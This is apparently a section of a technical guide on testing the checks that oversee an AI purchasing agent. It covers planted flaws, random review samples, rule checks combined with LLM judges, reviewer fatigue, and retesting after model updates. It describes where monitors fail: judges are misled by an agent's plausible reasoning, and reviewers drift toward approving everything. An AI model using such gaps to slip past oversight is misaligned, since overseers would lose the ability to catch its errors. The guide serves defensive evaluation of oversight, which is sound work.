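Planted flaws can be too easy to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, but models found nearly all the errors in the first version. Deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure, created errors that were harder to find. Someone testing checks on purchasing decisions could likewise delete a delivery record.

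A planted flaw can also have a label that reveals it was planted. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), the planted claims' identifiers contained the word "SEED", which a language model could take as a sign that the claims were fake.

As with other test cases, repeated runs on the same planted flaw don't enlarge the sample. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But the three runs on each flawed system always agreed, so the researchers counted 24 independent results, which gave an interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate.

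Checks that ask the agent again, such as repeated sampling or a prompt ensemble, can't be tested by planting flaws in old records, because writing "supplier B" into a record doesn't change what the agent would choose. The tester instead needs decisions that the agent actually got wrong. Han argues that any measure of overlap should use the agent's own errors, because a check built on a similar model may share the agent's blind spots. He cites work by Tsui (2025) in which 14 open models failed to correct an average of 64.5% of their own errors, although they caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

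#### Using labelled past decisions

Past decisions include the agent's own errors, but a company often knows whether a decision was right only if someone flagged it. Those cases alone can't be used to measure what the checks missed, so the owner also has to review a random sample of unflagged decisions.

Suppose a reviewer finds 4 flawed orders in a random sample of 200 from the 875 that the rule check let through. That suggests about 17 or 18 flawed orders among the 875, but the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 44. The rule check's true catch rate could be anywhere from 41% to 86%. Planted flaws give a more precise estimate for the kinds of flaw the tester thought of, and the random sample can reveal other kinds.

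*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker of scientific papers in two ways. The researchers planted 90 mistakes to measure how many the checker caught. People then reviewed all 316 problems it had flagged in a set of published papers to measure how many of the flags were right.

### Experiments that combine checks

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) is the closest test on agents. Ghafouri copied correct records of agents working in a test system for electronic health records and planted one error in each copy, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory test. The study tested six open-weight judges on 416 flawed copies.

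A rule-based checker caught 71% of the errors, a majority vote of the judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. If their misses were independent, the two together would catch 1 − 0.29 × 0.13, or 96%, so the rules and the judges seem to have missed mostly different errors. The false alarms are harder to assess because Ghafouri accepted a record as correct only if it passed a strict rule-based check. Rules of that kind had little chance to raise a false alarm on those records, and they may raise more in practical use.

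The judges' success depended heavily on what they could read. The table's middle column shows the share of flawed copies the judges flagged minus the share of correct originals they flagged. It covers errors that left the agent's final answer unchanged. In every row, the judges had the same instruction to examine each step.

| What the judge saw | Difference in flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
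| Task and final answer | −1 point | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 46 points | 39% |
| Also the data that came back | 81 points | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 81 points | 6% |

Giving judges the agent's reasoning brought no overall gain, and it lowered detection of misreported values by 18 points. This fits the idea that a plausible explanation can mislead a judge. An owner should therefore give judges the original data and test whether they do better without the agent's reasoning.

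Other experiments support combining rules with language models, though they test the two separately. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a program found all 553 planted faults, while model judges with the same evidence found 62%, or 58% when they also had a calculator. But in *EngTrace* (2025), researchers planted 60 conceptual errors in engineering solutions by misstating a rule or formula without changing any digits. The programmed checks flagged none of them, and four model judges each labelled at most about a third as errors, so combining the checks with any one of those judges would still miss most conceptual errors.

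In Litvak's test, the best single system found 71 of the 100 planted errors, and pooling all the systems found 93. Running the same model three times added nothing. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. But the eleven systems on Litvak's main list made 3,641 comments on ten papers, counting duplicates, and nobody checked how many were right. Someone who wanted all 93 errors would have to sort through several hundred comments per paper.

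#### A flag has to lead to an action

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. A language model annotated the runs. Because the sample excludes successful runs, it can't show how often flags prevent failure.

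It therefore helps to decide in advance what each flag does. In the purchasing system, a flag could block the order until a person or a calculation clears it.

### Comparing a combination with its best part

A combination of checks usually costs more than any one of them, so it should be compared with spending the same money on the best check alone. In the purchasing example, the rule check and the judge, with the measured overlap, together catch 35 flawed orders and raise about 215 flags. The owner could loosen the rule check until it also raises 215 flags. If it then catches 36 flawed orders, the judge is not worth its computing cost. Another useful comparison is to spend the judge's budget on random reviews. In each comparison, both options should run on the same orders so that the tester can compare them case by case.

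The owner can also compare the cost of the extra reviews with the money they save. With this overlap, the judge adds about 90 flags and finds 5 more flawed orders. If each flawed order costs 5,000 and each review costs 100, reviewing the flags costs 9,000 and saves 25,000, provided that reviewers correct all five orders. The extra reviews cost more than they save if each costs more than about 275, even without counting the cost of running the judge.

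*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) compared ways of checking a model's answer at stated costs. Eight open-weight models answered 6,000 questions. The score is again the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Model calls | Score | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer plus another sample from the same model | 2 | 0.754 | $0.14 |
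| Answer plus the same model with another prompt | 2 | 0.787 | $0.14 |
| Answer plus a model from another family | 2 | 0.819 | $0.14 |
| Answer plus both another prompt and another family | 3 | 0.852 | $0.21 |
| Agreement among 3 samples from one model | 3 | 0.808 | $0.21 |
| Agreement among 10 samples from one model | 10 | 0.829 | $0.71 |

Shared errors explain much of this pattern. When the original answer was wrong, another sample from the same model repeated the error in 41% to 77% of cases, depending on the task. The range was 27% to 55% with another prompt and 19% to 44% with a model from another family.

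The difference in score between the three-call method and a method that measures agreement among three or five samples fell below one point when Chejarla drew the samples from two model families instead of one. Most of the benefit came from using different models, and the exact rule for combining their answers mattered little.

The strict version acts only when all the answers agree. It acted on 70% of questions, which included 16% of the errors. On average the models were wrong on about 236 of every 1,000 questions, so the system would act on 700 answers, about 38 of them wrong, and send 300 to a person, about 198 of them wrong. That cuts the error rate among automatic answers from 24% to about 5%. A flagged answer is also much more likely to be wrong than in the purchasing example, because the base rate of errors is much higher.

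A more sophisticated method can also lose its apparent advantage when a simpler one gets the same amount of computation. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (Li, 2026) compared a program that learned which prompt changes caused errors with one that picked changes at random. In the last comparison, each program made the same number of model calls, and the learning program produced 14 apparent errors while the random one produced 12. The errors came from 13 distinct prompts, 12 of which both programs found. Li counted an error only after a review confirmed that the prompt was valid and that the scoring program had read the answer correctly.

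### Choosing which decisions get a costly check

Large or irreversible orders should get a thorough check even if a quick check doesn't flag them, because one mistake can cost more than many reviews. For other orders, an owner might ask a person to review only those on which the agents' votes are close. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni (2026) uses a mathematical model of nine agents that vote yes or no to show when this approach fails.

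Each agent normally errs 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases misleading evidence affects all of them. A verifier with a 2% error rate can replace the agents' vote in about a quarter of cases. The table shows the final error rate for different ways of choosing the cases it decides.

| Agents' error rate with misleading evidence | Check close votes | Check at random | Check where the expected gain is largest |
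|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 6.7% |

If each agent errs in 90% of misleading cases, all nine agree on the wrong answer in 0.9⁹, or 39%, of those cases. As a result, 24% of unanimous votes are wrong, and checking them first is the most useful. However, this calculation doesn't use real language models, and a buyer won't know the rate of shared failure beforehand. It is therefore sensible to start by checking a random sample of decisions, including unanimous ones. This also provides the labelled cases needed to estimate what the quick checks miss.

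### How much reviewers can handle

Flagging a flawed order helps only if the reviewer then corrects it. In an invented example, a reviewer reads 125 flags carefully and corrects 27 of the 30 flawed orders among them (90%). An extra check raises the total to 215 flags, including 35 flawed orders, but the reviewer now hurries and corrects only about 25 of them (70%). The extra check has therefore reduced the number of flawed orders corrected. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes the same effect in a model where every escalation uses up some of the reviewer's attention.

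Records of real use also support this. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who reviewed code written by AI agents. Over time, approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of Copilot's code and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin's. Better code could also have raised approval, but changes in reviewers' comments fitted habit better than growing trust alone. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to 105 of 290 problem reports, and 80 of those involved automatic approval. Some users had switched it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

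An owner can also test reviewers with planted flaws. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting known-bad outputs into the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload. The system must block these planted orders even if a reviewer approves them. A rejection should count as a catch only if the reviewer names the planted flaw, since a reviewer who rejects orders at random will also stop some bad ones. If the catch rate falls as the queue grows, the owner can add reviewers, drop the check that produces the fewest correct flags, or let the system handle low-risk, reversible orders alone.

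### Retesting after repairs and model updates

The owner should set aside cases for the final test before starting a repair. Suppose someone tries ten new prompts on 200 cases, and every prompt has a true flaw rate of 10%. By luck alone, the best of the ten will show a rate of about 7%. Testing that prompt on the reserved cases corrects the estimate. If the owner changes the prompt again in response to the result, the next test needs new cases.

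Both the agent and its checks need retesting after a model update. Litvak notes that several model names in the experiment were aliases, which means the provider can replace the underlying model without changing the name. The commercial review tools showed no version, so Litvak recorded the date of each run. Running the checks on a fixed set of planted flaws every week and after announced updates can reveal changes in them, as reference orders can for the agent. The overlap between checks also needs to be measured again, because a new judge may miss different flaws even if its catch rate stays the same.

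Some signs of a failing check can also appear when the check is working, so the owner needs a test to tell which is the case. The tests in this table are inferences from the evidence above.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Models agree more, but accuracy on labelled cases stays flat | The labelled cases are out of date | Label a fresh random sample, including unanimous decisions |
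| Flags vanish after a prompt change | The repair worked | Plant flaws in records made with the new prompt |
| Reviewers approve everything | The flagged orders were sound | Put planted flaws in the queue |
| Test results change after a model update | Chance | Repeat the test, with the old version alongside if it is still available |

The false-alarm rate gives a quick way to test whether a repair explains a drop in flags. The rule check wrongly flags 10% of sound orders, so it should raise about 100 flags per 1,000 orders even if the agent never makes a mistake. If a new prompt cuts the flags from 125 to 100, a perfect repair could be the reason. But if they fall to 40, the check must be responding differently to the new records, and the owner should plant flaws in those records to see whether the check catches them before relying on the lower count.
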